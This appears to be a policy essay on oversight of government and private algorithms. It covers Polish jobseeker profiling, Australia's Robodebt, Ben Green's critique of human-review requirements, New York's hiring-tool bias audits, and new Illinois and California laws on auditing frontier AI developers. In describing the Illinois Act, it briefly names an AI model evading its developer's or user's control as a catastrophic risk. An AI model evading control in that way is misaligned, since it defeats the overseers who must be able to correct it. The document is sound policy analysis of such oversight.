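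Because advisers entered most of the answers, they could choose answers that produced the profile they wanted. Suppose an office handles 1,000 jobseekers. Advisers override the software's result for 10 of them, and for another 50 they change an answer to get the result they want. The official override rate is 1%, but people determined the outcome in 6% of cases. These workarounds aren't necessarily good oversight. An adviser might use one to help a single mother get training or to get rid of a difficult client, and nobody can review the reason because the record shows only that the adviser accepted the software's result.

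A national average also hides differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively decided in some places, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. If 90 offices never override the software and ten equally large ones do so in 10% of cases, the average is 1%. An inspector who compared offices with similar clients could find out whether managers were suppressing overrides. The software could also record answers that advisers changed after seeing a result. Advisers could choose a profile for a sample of jobseekers before the computer did, which would show how often they really disagreed.

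A higher override rate would not necessarily have been better. Judges in several American jurisdictions often reject a computer's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has raised the number of people detained.

### Faults that no adviser could correct

Even an attentive adviser with plenty of time couldn't have fixed the Polish system. Internal documents show that the ministry tuned the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. The law said that help should be appropriate to each person's needs, which don't come in fixed proportions. The shares HIIG gives suggest that the formula also missed its targets.

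Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analysis. One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. Willingness to work without a contract counted as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires a written one. An adviser could move an individual to another profile but could not change the quotas or the questions.

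Outside bodies could challenge the whole system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the government in 2018. The government abolished the system in 2019.

The tribunal ruled narrowly, objecting that a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, specified the data the software used. Parliament could have met this objection and kept the quotas by putting the same list in the act.

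### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In both countries, the harm came mainly from the decision to adopt a bad method. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that lawmakers neglect this decision because they expect human reviewers to fix the problems later. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 laws and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" to mean individual review, in which a person judges a particular output, and not the work of an auditor or a court.

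Green first objects that people oversee algorithms badly, partly because of automation bias, which neither training nor explanations reliably prevent. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. It is also odd to ask staff to notice when software is wrong, since governments usually buy it because they think it predicts better than those staff do.

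In the second, more original objection, Green argues that requiring human oversight makes a bad system look safe, which makes it easier to adopt. It also lets an agency promote software as objective, then blame the person using it when something goes wrong. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although his department had chosen the technology.

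Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant would reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. But the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may never change a sentence.

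### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green proposes a two-stage process in which the agency must first publish a written case for using the algorithm. Some uses should be banned however accurate the software is. For other uses, how the work should be divided between staff and the algorithm depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
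|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must also show that they can do so effectively. Green suggests testing this in a laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and continuing to monitor overrides after launch.

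In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the case and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. Before adopting it, city departments must report on how they would use it, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the council's approval.

### Would this have stopped either scheme?

The Polish case closely fits Green's argument. The ministry presented the software as an advisory tool, and advisers' right to reject its results made it seem less powerful than it was. Matching help to a person's needs takes a lot of discretion, and the formula wasn't trustworthy, so Green's proposal would have left the decision to people alone. The ministry would also have struggled to write a convincing case for quotas it had set in advance.

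Parliament approved the general law on profiling in March 2014 without seeing the formula, which the ministry kept secret. Democratic approval adds little unless the people voting know what the software does, so Green's demand for a public report is more important than the vote.

Robodebt fits less well, because the scheme had removed the official who checked each debt, so nobody defended it by pointing to that official. It is better evidence for the second half of Green's proposal. Working out a benefit from fortnightly earnings takes little discretion, so a computer with reliable earnings data could do nearly all of it. The average was unreliable, and the department could easily have tested it on a few hundred old cases for which it already had payslips. The false debts would have been obvious.

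A department that gave the cabinet a misleading proposal might also have published a misleading report. Someone independent, with access to the data and the legal advice, would have to check the evidence. Voters may also approve of a harsh scheme when it affects an unpopular minority, as people on benefits often are. Majority support for Robodebt wouldn't have made the debts real, so claimants would still have needed courts.

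### What individual review can still do

The best reply to Green is that his evidence mostly concerns people who are asked to improve on a prediction, such as judges estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. A welfare officer checking a debt can look up what the person earned in March 2012, which settles the matter. An officer with the payslips would have caught the false debt in the worked example within minutes, without understanding the software or being better at statistics. Human review of predictions doesn't always fail either. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's mistakes.

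Some of the Polish failures also had little to do with the limits of human judgement. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A ministry can hire more advisers, stop managers from punishing overrides, and require a reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. Green accepts that better design might help, but says that how much it would help is an open question.

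This reply weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't address the objection that having people oversee a bad algorithm can legitimise it. Better-trained Polish advisers would have moved more people into the right profile, and the ministry could have cited those corrections as proof that its quotas were harmless.

Green would allow individual review, but only if agencies first prove that it works. For Robodebt, that proof would have been easy to get, and it would have favoured the compliance officers whom the scheme replaced. An agency that wants to remove reviewers should meet the same standard, because they may be catching mistakes that nobody has counted.

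## Independent audits of hiring tools and of frontier AI developers

Someone outside the department should have tested Robodebt's income averaging before it was used on claimants. An audit by an outside firm can provide this kind of test. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models.

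The hiring rules protect workers, and the Illinois law concerns public security and public health because it targets events that could kill or injure dozens of people. The Proportionality Test Directive lists all of these interests. Both the hiring rules and the Illinois law require the auditor to be independent of the company it examines, but that company chooses and pays the auditor.

### Which hiring tools New York's law covers

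New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion, but only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as the employer relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

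If 5,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter opens only the top 100 applications, the software has in effect rejected 98% of the applicants without anyone reading what they wrote. Yet the employer may claim that the ranking was one of several factors and counted for no more than the interview. DCWP might well disagree, but only if it finds out about the tool. Employers could make the same argument about the word "primarily" in California's SB 947.

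### Who may carry out the audit

DCWP's rule bars people from auditing a tool if they have helped to use, develop or distribute it, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct financial interest in either. The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement, but doesn't need a licence or any particular training.

The rule also gives auditors a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could examine the same tool and publish different results, for example if one used an employer's records and the other used test data, which the law allows when there are no records. An employer can get quotes from both and hire the one who asks fewer questions.

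### What the impact ratio measures

The main measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

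American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, a standard that RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) calls the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP has confirmed that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to the results, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but it can mislead in both directions.

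| Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | The gap could easily be chance |
| 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 | The gap is almost certainly not chance |
| 900 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 0.89 | The tool rejects women twice as often as men |

In the first row, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the tool treated men and women alike. In the last row, the tool passes the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

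A tool that picked names at random from a large pool would score close to 1.00, so a good ratio doesn't show that the tool selects suitable people. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups vary widely by chance. But among 5,000 applicants, the tool could then reject all 99 members of such a group without affecting the published figures.

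For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits that firms had conducted under the law and built software to automate the required tests. They too found problems with the data, the choice of groups and the ratio. Both work for Eticas, a company that sells audits, so they stand to gain from more demanding rules. This is a reason to check their conclusions, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic above.

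### Why a low number of audits is hard to interpret

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only 19 audits linked to New York City's law in its first six months. That is a small number for a city of New York's size, and it may reflect widespread noncompliance. But the paper also notes that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, so outsiders don't know how many audits there should have been.

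Suppose a researcher checks the websites of 1,000 employers and finds that 20 have posted audits. The compliance rate is 80% if 25 of the employers use a covered tool, but 5% if 400 do. The researcher can't tell which from the websites, because an employer that breaks the law and an employer that reads CVs by hand both post nothing.

The audits that do appear are probably a flattering selection. RiskTemplate, which sells compliance documents, warns employers that publishing a bad ratio hands ammunition to anyone suing them for discrimination. So an employer whose tool scores 0.67 has a good reason to conclude that the tool isn't really covered, or to stop using it, while an employer whose tool scores 0.95 loses nothing by publishing. (Dropping a biased tool would of course be a success for the law, and it too would leave no trace on the website.)

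### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies it examined, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, which routed only three correctly. DCWP had received two complaints in two years.

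The 17 were potential problems, not proven violations, and one company may account for several. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is too wide to be explained by differences of opinion. Even if an outside auditor is hired, someone at the regulator has to be able to read a bias audit and see what is wrong with it.

The two complaints are very weak evidence of how well employers behaved. According to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, and DCWP had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which are the cases that matter most.

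DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and more proactive reviews. Reviewing posted audits more carefully will help catch bad ones, but it won't identify employers that should have posted an audit and didn't. To find them, the city could ask software vendors for lists of their New York customers, or require larger employers to declare each year whether they use a covered tool and, if they use an uncovered one, why it falls outside the law. A false declaration is much easier to punish than a private decision not to disclose. However, thousands of employers with nothing to report would also have to fill in the form.

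### What Illinois will require of frontier developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state AI safety law for large developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require annual independent audits.

Companies must be audited if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small company with an equally powerful model is exempt from the audit but must still publish some information and report serious incidents.

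The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Unlike in a bias audit, the auditor examines whether the developer's own practices are in order rather than checking decisions about individuals.

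From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Every year it must also hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with this part of the Act.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

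The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report also lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited. The Dutch fine was a far larger share of Uber's revenue.

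### Auditing a company against its own rules

Under the Act, the developer decides how dangerous a model must be to need extra precautions. The auditor then checks whether the developer has followed its own framework.

Auditing developers against their own safety frameworks can tempt them to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives a biology student noticeable help with a dangerous pathogen, and another promises to delay a model only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step. Both then release a model that falls between the two thresholds. The first developer has broken its framework, so its auditor reports a material deviation and it may have to pay a penalty. The second gets a clean report, even though its model is equally dangerous.

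Developers face some limits on how far they can take this. The framework is public, so critics can compare it with others. A developer must publish its reasons for materially changing its framework and explain how it incorporates national and international standards. But the explanation requirement does not oblige it to meet any particular standard, and the official standards for the most serious risks are still immature.

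An annual audit may also come too late, because the Act doesn't require the auditor to finish before a model goes on sale. A developer could release a model in February and replace it in October, and the auditor could report on both the following January. Such an audit can reveal careless habits but can't stop a particular release.

The Act also leaves unclear how much of the report the state will see. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, and the Act gives them access on request to the report "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one. If officials don't, the auditor that the developer hired will be the only outsider who knows what was redacted.

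### California registers auditors and designates experts

Illinois requires audits but has no official list of qualified auditors. California's law on frontier developers requires no independent audit of their compliance, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), but in September 2026 the state enacted two laws about the people who might do such audits.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an applicant submits its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and an account of the standards it applies, but doesn't take an exam. The state must also print a notice saying that registration is not an endorsement.

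California has formally restricted who may do the work, but it doesn't require proof of a qualification. An auditing firm must assign people who collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, and the firm itself judges whether they do until someone complains.

The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship with the audited company that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. It also may not audit a system it helped to design or run. Someone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. The auditor's report must disclose any serious gaps in the evidence or access it received, which would help readers tell a thorough audit from a hurried one.

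Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a leading AI developer can therefore sign a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The companion law, SB 813, gives the same state agency until January 2028 to begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups to identify standards. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary.

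Early drafts gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If an approved body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The summary of the final law does not mention this presumption. Dropping it protects victims when a certifier has been careless, but it also gives developers less reason to seek certification.

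Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects further auditing requirements from other states and possibly from Congress, where members introduced a bipartisan bill in July (MLex, 2026). If a federal law imposes equivalent duties, including independent audits, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead of the state's.

### Promises to let outsiders in

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The accord, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

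Earlier that month, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn of a dangerous test result the day it arrives, whereas an annual auditor might read about it months later.

But evaluators who share an office with the developers for a year may come to see things the developers' way, and a company that invited them voluntarily can withdraw the invitation. They would offer much more protection if their contracts let them report a danger to a public authority without asking the company first.

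### There is no AI auditing profession yet

A financial auditor has passed exams, applies published accounting and auditing standards, and answers to a regulator that can end their career. None of this is generally true of AI auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, and its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without such standards would promote inconsistent audits, Citizen Portal reported. The chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied in effect that business couldn't function without audited accounts and that AI needs the same kind of public confidence.

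The Chamber is right about the standards, but its conclusion doesn't follow. If lawmakers wait for a mature auditing profession before requiring audits, few people will have a reason to enter it. But New York's experience suggests that the early audits will be uneven, and that lawmakers shouldn't let companies treat them as certificates of safety.

California partly solved the problem by relying on an existing profession. Licensed accountants who register as AI auditors meet the new independence rules by following their own professional code, and the state's accountancy board investigates them if they break the law, so they have something to lose. Their licence shows that they know how to gather evidence and resist pressure from a client, which is a large part of auditing, but it doesn't show that they can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good. A competent team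 for a frontier audit would probably need both accountants, or people with similar skills, and specialists who have tested models themselves.

Many of those specialists work for the developers. A strict ban on auditors with past or future ties to a developer could leave hardly anyone to do the audits, which may be why legislators settled for looser rules.

### When the audited company pays

The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result is necessary, but it leaves in place the main incentive, which is to keep the client. If an audit earns a firm $2 million a year and the firm hopes to keep the client for ten years, $20 million depends on the client's goodwill. The developer doesn't have to offer a bonus for a favorable report, because it can hire another firm next year.

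Company audits have the same weakness, but investors and lenders who rely on the accounts may sue the auditor, regulators inspect auditors' work, and in Britain a reckless auditor can be prosecuted. The Illinois Act penalizes developers who miss an audit or break their framework, but it contains no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

Cooley compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The European rules, in Articles 37 and 42, are stricter in several ways.

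| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work for the audited company | No express rule beyond financial interests | Auditor can't assess its own work | No related non-audit services for 12 months before or after |
| Years with the same auditor | No limit | No limit | At most ten in a row |
| Response to a bad report | Publish it, with redactions | Up to other laws | Explain within a month what the platform will do about it |
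| Who gets the full report | The developer, and unclear for the state | The audited company | The platform, the national regulator and the European Commission |

The last row probably shows the most important difference. Regulators can still read passages that a platform blacks out before publication, so they can judge both the platform and the auditor, which an outsider with a redacted copy can't do. Platforms face a problem similar to the one in Illinois, though, because the EU act requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures against broad social risks and leaves the auditor to work out what those words mean.

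### Three possible remedies and what they would cost

The most direct remedy for the payment problem is to have someone other than the audited company choose the auditor. A state agency could assign firms at random from an approved list and pay them from a fund that developers finance. A firm would then gain nothing by pleasing the company it audits. Illinois already charges large developers the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect audit fees in the same way.

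One drawback is that a new auditor may need months to understand how a developer works. Assigning each firm for three years without renewal would reduce this problem. The bigger difficulty is that there may not be enough competent firms in 2028 for random assignment to work. The agency could also compile the list of firms badly, which would affect every developer.

Accreditation would deal with competence. An accrediting body could give candidates a model or a set of company records with faults planted in it and count how many they find, much as the Dutch authority suggests testing human reviewers. The results would be better evidence of an auditor's ability than the 500-word description of services that California asks for. But a demanding scheme is expensive and may protect firms that are already accredited from competition. Even for the simple register in the July 2025 version of AB 1405,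 the responsible agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered all of it, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but the fee might deter a university group.

A guaranteed right of access would help even a good auditor. Illinois promises access to "materials", which clearly includes documents but may not include the chance to run new tests on the model. An auditor who can't run new tests can confirm that the developer did the tests it described, but can't tell whether different tests would have found something worse.

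Developers have a serious reason to object, because everyone with access could cause a leak, and a stolen frontier model could do more harm than a poor audit. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, the risk would be about 1% with ten auditors and almost 10% with 100. Working on the developer's premises sensibly reduces that risk. A ban on removing notes is harder to defend. California wants auditors to keep the evidence for their conclusions for ten years, and an auditor in Illinois who had to leave every note behind would have no record of how they reached their conclusions if the report later turned out to be wrong.
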